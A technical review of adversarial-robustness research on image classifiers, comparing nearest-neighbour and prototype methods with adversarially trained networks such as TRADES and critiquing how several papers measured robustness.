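Hagai and Weiss trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized convolutional network, in several ways on each task. One version used the recommended TRADES settings. For another, they tried up to 600 combinations of settings per task and kept the one with the highest L-infinity accuracy. They attacked the networks with APGD-CE, an improved form of PGD and one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. The table gives average accuracy on test images.

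| Test | 1-NN | Standard network | TRADES, recommended | TRADES, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 75.1% | 86.0% | 95.2% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 58.8% | 32.5% | 58.5% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 1.74 | 53.0% | 13.5% | 14.1% | 27.9% |
| MNIST, clean | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | 79.4% | 3.3% | 89.0% | 97.1% |
| MNIST, L2 8.4 | 85.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
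| Fashion-MNIST, clean | 97.4% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | 72.7% | 5.6% | 64.6% | 79.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, L2 8.4 | 71.2% | 4.0% | 0.1% | 2.1% |

Tuned TRADES won on all three datasets under L-infinity, the norm it was trained for, and 1-NN won on all three under L2. With the recommended settings, TRADES only tied with 1-NN on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity. It also took about two hours to train on each CIFAR-10 task, while 1-NN took a third of a second to index its images.

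Hagai and Weiss averaged the L2 and L-infinity accuracies into a combined score. 1-NN scored 82.4% against 48.9% for tuned TRADES on MNIST, 71.9% against 40.6% on Fashion-MNIST, and 55.8% against 50.6% on CIFAR-10. On 36 of the 45 CIFAR-10 tasks, 1-NN did at least about as well as TRADES. The claim that 1-NN is more robust when both norms count is based on these scores.

### What the combined score measures

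The average of a classifier's accuracies under two attacks can be higher than the share of images on which it withstands both. For example, a classifier that withstands L-infinity attacks only on one half of the images and L2 attacks only on the other half averages 50%, but withstands both on none of them.

Hagai and Weiss set each L2 budget to the length of a perturbation that changes every value by the full L-infinity budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), so its L2 budget is 8/255 × √3072 = 1.74. Every perturbation within the L-infinity budget also fits within this L2 budget, so an image that withstands all the L2 attacks withstands all the L-infinity attacks too. Accuracy under both attacks is therefore the same as the L2 accuracy. On CIFAR-10 that is 53.0% for 1-NN and at most 27.9% for tuned TRADES, so the averaging made the lead of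 1-NN look smaller than it was.

But this also means that the L2 test is a much harder version of the L-infinity test. Its budget of 1.74 is enough to turn one black pixel completely white, which changes three values by 1 each and has a length of √3, or about 1.73. The L-infinity budget lets each value change by only 0.03. The usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, less than a third of 1.74. Hagai and Weiss nonetheless describe the L2 perturbations as only slightly different from those in training, and found them almost invisible on CIFAR-10.

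A constant classifier is also an unusually strong baseline on a two-class task. If it always answers "dog", it is right half the time, and no perturbation can change its answer. Its combined score would be 50%, almost level with tuned TRADES on CIFAR-10 and higher than tuned TRADES on the other two datasets. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 1-NN beat this constant classifier by only three percentage points. TRADES did much worse than the constant classifier, which is a real failure, but a classifier can beat TRADES on this test without being good at recognising dogs.

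### Perfect accuracy on the training images

On the CIFAR-10 training images, 1-NN kept 100% accuracy under both norms, while tuned TRADES kept 74.6% under L-infinity and 29.3% under L2. Hagai and Weiss take this as a sign that adversarial training fails to robustly learn even its own training examples.

For 1-NN, though, a perfect score on training images is nearly automatic. The nearest stored example to a training image is the image itself, at distance 0. The margin guarantee is therefore half the distance to the nearest image of the other class, so 1-NN is robust as long as that image is more than twice the budget away. This would hold even if the labels were shuffled at random. 1-NN would keep 100% accuracy on the training images, measured against the shuffled labels, but would do no better than chance on new ones.

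Hagai and Weiss prove, as Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri did earlier, that 1-NN approaches perfect robust accuracy on new images as the training set grows, provided the classes are well separated. With 10,000 training images per CIFAR-10 task, 1-NN was still far from that limit. Under L2, its robust accuracy was 100% on training images but only 53.0% on test images.

### Signs that the networks were poorly trained

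The standard networks had oddly low clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 93.0% as normal for a ResNet-18 on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Hagai and Weiss's standard ResNet-18 averaged only 86.0% on tasks with two classes, which should be easier. Each task had a fifth as many training images, but a lack of data can't be the whole reason, because a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on the same images reached 95.2%.

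Adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared the CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench's L-infinity list with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, and found that the robust ones were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average. The standard networks in the two-class tasks also kept 32.5% accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255, although such networks usually keep almost none.

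None of this affects the 1-NN figures, but it suggests that the training recipe didn't suit these small tasks and that better-trained networks might also have done better under attack. On CIFAR-10, a version of TRADES trained on both L2 and L-infinity perturbations had 28.6% accuracy under L2 attack, barely above the tuned version's 27.9%. Training directly against a kind of attack usually helps much more than that, so this result is weak evidence that networks can't learn to resist both kinds.

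### The MNIST L2 result can't be exact

On MNIST, as on CIFAR-10, the L2 budget includes every perturbation within the L-infinity budget, so a classifier's exact L2 accuracy can't exceed its exact L-infinity accuracy on the same images. But Hagai and Weiss report 85.4% under L2 and 79.4% under L-infinity for 1-NN, so at least one of these figures is wrong as a measure of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the 1-NN figures are no higher under L2 than under L-infinity.

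The 85.4% is also far too high in itself. The median L2 distance for 1-NN on all ten digits is about 1.5. Two-digit tasks are easier, but the exact mean distance for 3s against 5s, with 1,000 training images of each, was 2.475. At most 29% of the digits could then need a perturbation of 8.4 or more, because a larger share would by itself raise the mean above that figure.

A budget of 8.4 is so large that no classifier should be able to keep 85% accuracy. The average MNIST pixel has a value of about 0.13, so a typical digit contains about as much ink as 100 fully white pixels. The L2 distance between two such digits with different labels is at most √200, or about 14.1, even if their ink doesn't overlap. The image halfway between them is within 7.1 of both, so an attacker can turn either digit into that image, and any classifier will get at least one of them wrong. If most digits can be paired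 off in this way, true robust accuracy can't be much above 50%.

Several things could have produced the 85.4%:

- **Different test images.** Hagai and Weiss used 100 test images per MNIST task, or 4,500 in all. Two random samples of that size would typically differ by about one percentage point, not six, so this can't explain the gap.
- **Pixel scaling.** Programs often divide MNIST pixel values by their standard deviation, about 0.31. A budget of 8.4 on that scale is only 2.6 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, which would make a high accuracy more plausible. But if both tests used the same scale, the L2 budget would still include the whole L-infinity budget, and the order of the two figures would still be impossible.
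- **A weak attack.** If the L2 attack on 1-NN often missed perturbations that existed, it would make L2 accuracy look too high. This could explain both the size of the figure and the order.

Hagai and Weiss write that the robust accuracy of 1-NN can be calculated exactly, but their theorem gives only the margin guarantee. Using that guarantee as the measure would make 1-NN look less robust, not more, so a weak attack is the likelier explanation, perhaps together with a difference in scaling. Sitawarin and Wagner warned in 2020 that weak attacks can make classifiers based on k-NN look more robust than they are. Running an exact solver on the same tasks would show which explanation is right.

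The 85.4% shouldn't count as evidence for 1-NN. The 0.7% for TRADES at the same budget isn't very informative either, because many of the successful attacks may have changed the digit itself. When Hagai and Weiss also trained TRADES against such perturbations, with L2 norms of up to 8.4, its L-infinity accuracy fell from 97.1% to 5.8%. The remaining evidence is the L-infinity comparison on MNIST, where TRADES scored 18 points higher.

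### All ten CIFAR-10 classes

Two-class tasks make 1-NN look better at recognising photographs than it is. To label an image correctly among ten classes, 1-NN needs the nearest example of the right class to be closer than the nearest example of any of the other nine. Even without an attack, it gets an average of one in four of these two-class comparisons wrong, and its clean accuracy on all ten classes is only about 35%.

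At an L2 budget of 36/255, or 0.14, the exact figure from Voráček and Hein is 29.7%. 1-NN therefore loses about a sixth of its correct answers at that budget, whereas in the two-class tasks it lost only three in ten at a budget twelve times as large. These results are compatible because an attacker has nine times as many wrong-class images to aim for when there are ten classes. Still, given the MNIST result, the 53.0% for CIFAR-10 also needs checking with an exact method.

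Hagai and Weiss also ran a ten-class comparison between 1-NN and all 69 pretrained CIFAR-10 networks then available on RobustBench for L-infinity. One of the networks had trained on 50 million generated images as well as the real ones. At an L2 budget of 1.74, 1-NN was more robust than almost all the networks. A network trained with TRADES, for example, kept over 54% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 but less than 5% at this L2 budget, which is below the 10% that always predicting the same class would give on a balanced ten-class test set.

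The result shows how narrow the protection from L-infinity training can be, but it doesn't make 1-NN robust in absolute terms. Its accuracy at 1.74 must be below, and probably far below, the 29.7% it keeps at 0.14. The test also favoured 1-NN, because 1-NN compares images by L2 distance and none of the 69 networks had been trained for L2 robustness. Under L-infinity, the ranking on test images is reversed. The accuracy of 1-NN under attack can't exceed its clean accuracy of about 35%, while Bunzel reports an average of 53.4% at 8/255 for the 98 networks now on RobustBench's list.

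1-NN was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it stored only the 50,000 original training images. With a thousand times as many, the distance to the nearest image would typically fall by half if photographs have an intrinsic dimension of 10, but by only a fifth if the dimension is 30. Extra images would also bring wrong-class examples closer, so the gain in robustness could be small.

### The best CIFAR-10 networks in 2025 and 2026

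Networks have improved since the comparison. A large convolutional network by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first in *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, with 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists that 2024 network as the leader. 1-NN couldn't normally enter the ranking, because RobustBench requires defences to have usable gradients.

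MeanSparse, which removes small variations from a trained network's internal signals, is second on the list. Croce and colleagues give it 73.1%, while Bunzel gives 75.3% for the same network. The difference may come from a stronger attack, since RobustBench also accepts results from attacks outside AutoAttack and its goal is to list the best known figure for each network.

Wu and colleagues reached 95.8% clean and 75.0% robust accuracy with a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and learns how the patches relate. They trained it with TRADES, so the method that Hagai and Weiss tested is still competitive when the network and the training set are large enough. Much of the improvement came from generated training images. A smaller version had 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack when trained on CIFAR-10 images alone, and 73.8% when a diffusion model generated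 nine in ten of its training images.

Networks trained for L2 robustness also do far better than 1-NN at the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Wu and colleagues' transformer kept 86.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget. 1-NN has already fallen to 29.7% at 0.14, so the network leads by more than 56 percentage points. Robust networks are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. Bunzel puts the best ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 99.5%, nearly six points above MeanSparse.

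Hagai and Weiss's point about narrow protection still holds. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench under several norms and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points. Some researchers therefore train one network against several norms and measure union accuracy, the share of images that withstand all the attacks. In union accuracy, success under one norm can't offset failure under another, as it can in the average that Hagai and Weiss used.

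*S2O* (2026) adds a term based on the statistics of a network's weights to this kind of training. It reports the best union accuracy yet for a small residual network on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity, 1.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. The L2 budget is close to the 1.74 at which 1-NN beat the older networks, so this network would be a fairer comparison. Union accuracy is still low on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports 18.2% for its method, against 15.9% and 15.2% for two earlier ones.

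Hagai and Weiss present 1-NN on pixels as a simple example of a classifier that resists any small perturbation when the classes are well separated and the data are dense enough. They don't recommend it for classifying images, because its accuracy with a finite training set is "far from state-of-the-art". For practical use, they suggest running 1-NN in a different feature space, which could raise accuracy while keeping a guarantee.

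## Nearest neighbours on the features of a deep network

1-NN is inaccurate on photographs when it compares pixels. A deep network computes an embedding of an image at each layer, and in the later layers the embeddings of images from the same class usually lie close together. Several researchers therefore hoped that a neighbour search on these embeddings would combine the accuracy of a network with the robustness of nearest neighbours.

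### Neighbours at every layer

If a network mislabels an attacked image, one of its layers must have moved the image away from its own class and towards another. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, used this argument to justify checking all the layers, as follows:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way and store the embedding of every training image at each layer.
2. For a new image, find the 75 training images with the closest embeddings at each layer. Closeness here means cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.
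3. For each possible label, count the neighbours across all layers that have a different label.
4. Compare this count with the counts for 750 held-out images and their true labels. The label's score is the share of held-out images with a count at least as high.
5. Output the label with the highest score. That score is the prediction's credibility.

With four layers, for example, an image has 300 neighbours. If 280 of them are 4s, the count for the label 4 is the remaining 20. If 150 of the 750 held-out images have a count of 20 or more, the credibility is 20%.

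On clean MNIST digits, Deep k-NN was 99.1% accurate and the network alone 99.2%. Papernot and McDaniel then attacked the network and gave the perturbed images to both classifiers.

| Attack on the network | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of Deep k-NN |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, L-infinity 0.25 | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| BIM, L-infinity 0.25 | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.7% | 94.4% |

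For Deep k-NN, these were close to transfer attacks, since none of them accounted for the neighbour search. The Carlini-Wagner images lie only just past the network's boundary, so the 94.4% shows mainly that Deep k-NN has a different boundary.

Papernot and McDaniel put more weight on credibility. Most of Deep k-NN's mistakes under attack had low credibility, so a system could reject them. Credibility was also low for images that weren't digits. On pictures of letters it averaged 6%, while the network's average probability for its predicted digit was 33%.

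They also tried an attack aimed at Deep k-NN. The attack changes the input until its first-layer embedding is close to that of a "guide" image from another class. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, this fooled Deep k-NN on only 19.6% of MNIST digits, and many of the successful images had become ambiguous to people. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, it succeeded on 70.0% of images with a budget of 0.1.

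### Attacks that aim at the vote

An attacker can change a vote among neighbours by bringing the input close to many training images of one wrong class, without imitating any particular image. The attack in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) selects a group of nearby training images from a wrong class, then moves the input to bring its embedding and theirs within the typical distance of a k-th neighbour, at all layers together. To get a gradient, it replaces the sharp cutoff at the k-th neighbour with a smooth curve.

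The table gives their MNIST results for Deep k-NN. The mean size covers only perturbations that succeeded.

| Attack on Deep k-NN | Remaining accuracy | Mean L2 size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | – |
| Straight line towards the mean of another class | 13.1% | 4.41 |
| Guide image, L2 | 16.0% | 3.46 |
| Sitawarin and Wagner, L2 | 0.0% | 2.16 |
| Guide image, L-infinity 0.2 | 88.9% | 2.66 |
| Sitawarin and Wagner, L-infinity 0.2 | 17.4% | 3.48 |

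At an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the new attack reduced accuracy to zero, whereas the guide attack had failed on four out of five digits.

Credibility helped less than the 2018 results had suggested. Rejecting every image with a credibility below 10% reduced accuracy on clean digits to 91.2%, which is very low for MNIST, yet 28% of the adversarial images made with a budget of 0.2 still passed the threshold, as did 43% of those made with a budget of 0.3. The attack wasn't designed to raise credibility, so one that was could probably get more images through.

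Sitawarin and Wagner also attacked plain k-NN on pixels, with k = 75 and cosine distance. Its accuracy fell from 95.7% to 5.9% under the straight-line attack, with a mean L2 perturbation of 8.6, and to 9.9% under the new attack, with a mean of 6.6. Most of these perturbations were visible or changed the digit's meaning, according to their slides *On the Robustness of Deep k-Nearest Neighbor* (2019). When perturbations were limited to an L-infinity size of 0.2, accuracy under the new attack was 85.1%. That may reflect a weak attack more than a robust classifier, since the attacks of 2018 had fooled 1-NN on half the digits at 0.19.

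The 6.6 is not comparable with the median distance of 1.5 for 1-NN, so the two figures don't show that 75 neighbours are four times as robust as one. The median is based on the smallest perturbation that any of many attacks found for each image. The 6.6 is the average size at which a single attack stopped, and Sitawarin and Wagner warn that their settings could produce needlessly large perturbations. The 6.6 also leaves out every image on which the attack failed, while the median counts them all.

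### A defence in 2019 and a better attack in 2020

Later in 2019, Sitawarin and Wagner tested a defence in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*. They ran k-NN on a single layer of a network and tried networks trained in different ways, including an autoencoder, which learns without labels to compress an image and reconstruct it. The next table gives their main results, with k = 75 and Euclidean distance. They attacked k-NN with a modified version of their earlier attack and the networks with the Carlini-Wagner attack.

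| Dataset | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Mean L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | k-NN on pixels | 94.6% | 3.14 |
| MNIST | k-NN on autoencoder features | 95.1% | 3.07 |
| MNIST | Standard network | 98.8% | 1.47 |
| MNIST | k-NN on its features | 98.7% | 2.11 |
| MNIST | L2 adversarially trained network | 94.7% | 2.91 |
| MNIST | k-NN on its features | 97.3% | 3.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard network | 93.0% | 0.21 |
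| CIFAR-10 | k-NN on its features | 93.0% | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 adversarially trained network | 80.5% | 1.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | k-NN on its features | 79.5% | 2.30 |

Sitawarin and Wagner presented the 3.07 on MNIST and the 2.30 on CIFAR-10 as clearly better than the best earlier defences. The lead of 0.77 they reported on MNIST is the difference between 3.07 and the 2.3 that Schott and colleagues had reported for ABS, so it again compares a mean from one attack with a median from many.

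The autoencoder also contributed very little. Fooling k-NN on raw pixels took slightly larger perturbations than fooling k-NN on the autoencoder's features, and its clean accuracy was only half a point lower. On CIFAR-10, the standard network became easier to fool when k-NN replaced its last layer, so the 2.30 depended on adversarial training.

One result in the same paper suggested that the attack could miss small perturbations. When k-NN used features from a network trained against L-infinity perturbations, the gradient attack had difficulty finding adversarial examples, and the classifier looked very robust. The much slower Boundary Attack, run on 100 digits, found perturbations with a mean L2 size of about 2.0. Sitawarin and Wagner attributed the difference to gradient masking.

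In 2020, Sitawarin and Wagner used the stronger gradient attack they had tried on 3s and 5s to attack k-NN on all ten digits, both on pixels and on network features. They attacked 100 correctly classified MNIST images per classifier, with k = 5 for the pixel and single-layer versions and k = 75 for Deep k-NN.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Mean L2 size, 2019 attack | Mean L2 size, 2020 attack |
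|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN on pixels | 96.7% | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| Deep k-NN, standard network | 98.8% | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| k-NN on one layer, standard network | 99.1% | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| Deep k-NN, adversarially trained network | 97.7% | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| k-NN on one layer, adversarially trained network | 98.7% | 2.93 | 2.30 |

Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, fooling the standard network alone took a mean perturbation of 1.40, and fooling the adversarially trained one took 2.83. The adversarially trained network therefore required a larger mean perturbation than every k-NN defence, without any neighbour search. All these sizes are upper bounds, so a stronger attack on the network could narrow its lead. The network's robustness also came with lower clean accuracy, 96.5% compared with 98.7% for k-NN on one of its layers.

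The 2020 tests did not include the autoencoder or CIFAR-10, so there are no new figures to directly replace the autoencoder's 3.07 or the 2.30 on CIFAR-10. The closest comparisons suggest that both were too high. The new attack cut the figure for pixel k-NN by a third, and a similar cut would lower the autoencoder's to about 2.0. The figure for one layer of an adversarially trained network fell by a fifth, which would lower the 2.30 on CIFAR-10 to about 1.8. That is still above the 1.24 for the network alone, but a reduction measured on MNIST may not apply to photographs.

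The 2020 figures are evidence against the original hope. k-NN on the features of a standard network was more accurate than k-NN on pixels, but smaller perturbations fooled it.

Credibility did somewhat better in the 2020 tests. Forcing all the neighbours in Deep k-NN to come from the wrong class took a mean L2 perturbation of 4.03. Forcing about 98% of them to do so took 3.39 and gave a credibility of at least 27.5%. Perturbations of this size were clearly visible and contained parts of the target digit. Sitawarin and Wagner concluded that credibility might be a good filter for L2 attacks on MNIST, though a better attack could prove them wrong.

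### Fifty billion images as a defence

Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, applied neighbour search to ImageNet. Like Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, they assumed that perturbations push images off the surface of natural data, and expected an image's nearest natural neighbours to bring it back. Their defence searches a huge collection for the 50 images whose network features are closest to those of the input. The network then classifies these 50 images instead of the input, and the defence averages the predictions, giving more weight to confident ones.

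The L2 norm of each perturbation was at most 6% of the image's L2 norm, or roughly 0.03 per colour value for a typical photograph. In the "grey-box" test, PGD attacked the same ResNet-50 that the defence used, without taking the neighbour search into account. In the "black-box" test, the perturbations came from a smaller network.

| Image collection | Clean accuracy | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
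| No defence | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| 1.3 million ImageNet training images | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
| 100 million Flickr images | 61.3% | 30.9% | 39.5% |
| 1 billion images with relevant hashtags | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| 50 billion unselected images | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |

Choosing relevant images mattered more than having the largest collection, although searching the largest one, with 50 billion images, also required more compressed features. For collections built in the same way, each doubling in size raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Using features from earlier layers reduced the loss of accuracy under attack but also lowered accuracy on clean images.

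Dubey and colleagues then designed attacks on their own defence. The stronger one looks up the input's neighbours and changes the pixels to push the input's features away from theirs. When the attacker had the same billion images as the defender, the defence broke down. When each side had 500 million images, accuracy fell quickly as the overlap between the two collections grew. The defence still worked when there was little overlap, and they argued that few attackers could obtain the defender's exact collection. They acknowledged that relying on this is security by obfuscation, which fails against an attacker with full knowledge.

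Their attack picked its neighbours once, at the start, so it may have missed smaller perturbations. Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt the defence for MNIST, using the training set as the collection. With features from a standard network, the mean L2 size of the perturbations was 2.01 under their 2019 attack but 1.26 under their 2020 attack, which is below the 1.40 for the undefended network. They didn't test ImageNet and cautioned that the scheme would not necessarily fail there.

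### Neighbours in large pretrained models

Neighbour search on network features has since become common, because large pretrained models produce embeddings that work for many tasks without further training. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested it as a filter for sexual images. Their filter is a 1-NN classifier that compares an image's CLIP embedding with those of 1,500 images labelled safe, unsafe or borderline. CLIP is a model trained to match images with their captions.

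The filter recognised 91.6% of the unsafe images when they were unaltered. After an attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, it recognised 4.2% and labelled 89.0% as safe. The attacker knew the CLIP model but not the 1,500 stored images, and moved each unsafe image's embedding towards those of 16 other safe images.

That weakens the case for relying on a secret collection. An attacker who knows the embedding can aim for the region where a class lies without knowing which examples the defender has stored there. Hiding the examples may help more on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes instead of three, but Dubey and colleagues didn't try such an attack.

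Croce and colleagues got much better results by fine-tuning CLIP so that the embedding of a perturbed image stays close to the one the original CLIP gives the clean image. With this encoder, the same 1-NN filter recognised 92.2% of clean unsafe images and 75.0% of attacked ones. Attacks on safe images were more successful, reducing the share it labelled correctly from 88.6% to 50.6%. An attacker who also knew the stored images could probably cause more errors.

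Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, studied factory-inspection detectors that use even fewer stored images. The detectors store embeddings of small patches from a few pictures of flawless products, computed by DINOv2, a large vision model trained without labels. The more a new picture's patches differ from their nearest stored patches, the more likely the detector is to report a defect.

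Khan and Krawczyk measured AUROC, the probability that a defective product gets a higher score than a flawless one. Random guessing gives 50%. With four stored pictures per product, AUROC on a standard benchmark was 97.5% on clean images and 25.8% under PGD at 8/255, so under attack defective products usually scored lower than flawless ones. To obtain gradients, they trained a small network to predict the distance to the nearest stored patch and attacked that network instead.

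Their defence, which leaves DINOv2 unchanged, takes the median score over several slightly shifted copies of the picture and uses another small network to move perturbed embeddings back towards clean ones. This raised AUROC under the same attack to 76.2%, but an attack that took the defence into account reduced it to 67.1%. On the hardest of their three benchmarks, the corresponding figure was 55.4%, not much better than guessing.

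*Beyond Classification* (2025) found that flipping, blurring, JPEG compression and the removal of colour did DINOv2 little harm, while a plain PGD attack ruined its performance on every measure. *Dithering Defense* (2026) offers another defence for models that can't easily be retrained. It uses dithering, which rounds pixels to fewer levels while spreading the rounding errors over nearby pixels, and its tests include image retrieval with DINOv2. Photographs lack the mostly black and white pixels that made rounding so effective on MNIST.

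### From embeddings back to pixels

As with the LPIPS classifier, the margin guarantee for 1-NN on embeddings covers shifts of the embedding, not changes to the pixels. If an image's embedding is 4 away from the nearest example of the correct class and 6 away from the nearest example of any other class, no shift of the embedding shorter than 1 can change the label. But if the network magnifies a small change in the pixels 26 times, a perturbation with an L2 size of 0.04 can move the embedding by more than 1.

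That factor is realistic. In their 2019 work on defences, Sitawarin and Wagner measured how much networks could magnify very small changes to MNIST digits, and found an average of 26 for the standard network, 1.8 for the one trained against L2 perturbations and 1.5 for the autoencoder. An attacker benefits when the network magnifies a perturbation more than it magnifies the gap between classes. A network that multiplied every distance by 26 would give the attacker no advantage, because the margins would also be 26 times larger.

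A network that never increases distances removes this problem, because the guarantee then holds for pixels too. Sitawarin and Wagner trained an autoencoder whose encoder has this property and ran 1-NN on its layers. On raw pixels, the average guaranteed L2 distance was 0.96 and clean accuracy was 96.8%. On the encoder's last layer, accuracy rose to 97.5%, but the average guaranteed distance fell to 0.39 because the layers had also shrunk the distances between classes.

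## Prototypes on a network trained not to stretch distances

A penalty for stretching distances is a milder alternative to an encoder that can never increase them. In 2026, Khan and colleagues trained ordinary convolutional networks with such a penalty, then classified the embeddings with GLVQ prototypes.

### From embeddings to pixels

Their argument starts from a short theorem. Suppose a classifier gives the same label to every embedding within r of the embedding of an image x, and the network stretches distances from x by a factor of at most L. The whole model then gives the same label to every image within r/L of x. The proof takes two lines:

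1. If another image is within r/L of x, its embedding is within L × r/L = r of the embedding of x.
2. The classifier gives every embedding within r the same label, so both images get that label.

For a prototype classifier, r comes from the margin guarantee. If an image's embedding is 0.10 from the nearest right-class prototype and 0.18 from the nearest wrong-class one, r is half the difference, or 0.04. With L = 0.032, no perturbation with an L2 size below 0.04/0.032 = 1.25 can change the label.

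A small L isn't enough by itself, because shrinking all distances equally also shrinks the margins. Training has to reduce the stretching of small perturbations more than it reduces the gaps between classes.

### A penalty on random neighbours

For each training image x, Khan and colleagues create a neighbour y by adding Gaussian noise to the pixels. They write φ(x) for the embedding of x and add this penalty to the usual classification error, multiplied by a weight of 10:

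max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L²‖x − y‖²)

The penalty is zero when the network multiplies the distance between x and y by no more than the target L, which is 0.032. On MNIST the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, so a typical neighbour is 2.8 from the original image, and their embeddings can be at most 0.09 apart without a penalty. The method needs only one extra pass through the network for each batch of images, so it takes much less compute than adversarial training.

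Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty doesn't guarantee the target. The penalty measures stretching in random directions, while an attacker looks for the worst direction. On MNIST, the network maps 784 pixels to an embedding of 16 numbers. If the network is roughly linear near an image, at most 16 independent directions can change the embedding, and a random perturbation lies almost entirely in the other 768. The largest stretch is then at least √(784/16) = 7 times the typical stretch in random directions, and could be as much as 28 times.

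By this rough calculation, the trained MNIST network's largest stretch near a typical image is between about 0.2 and 0.8, although it stretched the sampled pairs by an average factor of 0.028, which looks close to the target. With L = 0.2, the safe radius in the example falls from 1.25 to 0.2.

Many sampled pairs also broke the constraint. Raising the penalty weight lowered their number, but on photographs it also greatly reduced accuracy. The table gives the share of pairs over the limit, then clean accuracy.

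| Dataset | Weight 1 | Weight 10 (used in the main tests) | Weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87% / 98.5% | 25% / 98.3% | 4% / 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% / 78.1% | 95% / 75.5% | 40% / 67.0% |
| Imagenette | 98% / 76.4% | 55% / 66.5% | 13% / 30.7% |

Khan and colleagues also varied the target, L. When L was 0.707 or more, the penalty was almost always zero, and they infer that ordinary training already keeps the stretch below that level. The measurement supports this only for random directions. Training with L = 0.032, the setting they chose, went almost exactly as it did with L = 0, which penalises any movement of the embedding. The method at that setting is therefore close to training the network to ignore random noise.

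A network's layers can instead be built to limit how much they stretch distances. *Robust image classification with 1-Lipschitz networks* (2025) compares such methods and introduces a convolutional layer with an explicit bound. The theorem would give a real certificate on such a network.

### Three classifiers on two networks

The experiment separates the effect of the prototypes from that of the penalty. For each dataset, Khan and colleagues trained one network with the penalty and one without, both with an ordinary linear last layer. They then froze the networks and tried three classifiers, or heads, on the embeddings:

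- the linear layer from the first stage;
- a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places flat boundaries so as to leave a wide margin between classes;
- GLVQ with one prototype per class.

Each prototype started as a random training image and stayed in pixel space, so a person can view it as an image. The network converts each prototype into an embedding before GLVQ measures distances.

The networks were small, with two convolutional layers for MNIST and three for the photographs. The Imagenette images came from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes and were 64 by 64 pixels. Khan and colleagues split each training set into five parts, trained on four and attacked the fifth, then averaged the results over the five choices of held-out part.

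The next table gives clean accuracy on all three datasets. The last column is the mean L2 size of the perturbations that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed on MNIST.

| Network and head | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette | Mean L2 size, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, linear | 98.2% | 79.0% | 73.2% | 0.91 |
| Standard, SVM | 98.3% | 78.8% | 78.1% | 0.91 |
| Standard, GLVQ | 97.8% | 79.2% | 76.4% | 1.57 |
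| Constrained, linear | 98.4% | 76.3% | 65.2% | 1.79 |
| Constrained, SVM | 98.5% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 1.79 |
| Constrained, GLVQ | 98.1% | 76.5% | 67.2% | 2.93 |

On MNIST both changes helped, and their effects roughly multiplied. The penalty increased the mean perturbation by a factor of 1.9 to 2.0, and replacing the linear head with GLVQ increased it by 1.6 to 1.7 times. The penalty had a slightly larger effect in this test, although Khan and colleagues call the head the dominant factor in their study as a whole.

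The L-infinity results on MNIST are similar. At a budget of 0.20, the constrained GLVQ model kept about 53% accuracy under PGD, while all three models on the standard network were close to zero. At the same budget, the constrained GLVQ model kept about 81% under the weaker fast gradient sign method.

The large effect of the head is surprising at first, because all three heads are linear classifiers. As on raw pixels, GLVQ is linear when it has one prototype per class. The heads differ only in where training puts the flat boundaries. Khan and colleagues expected the SVM to benefit as much as GLVQ, since both aim for wide margins, and they don't explain the difference.

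### Little improvement on photographs

On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed a mean L2 perturbation of 0.194 for GLVQ on either network. Raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 had cut the average stretch in random directions from 0.200 to 0.081, but it didn't make this attack any harder. Sitawarin and Wagner had measured 0.21 for an undefended CIFAR-10 network and 1.24 for an adversarially trained one. Their networks were different, but 0.194 is clearly at the undefended level.

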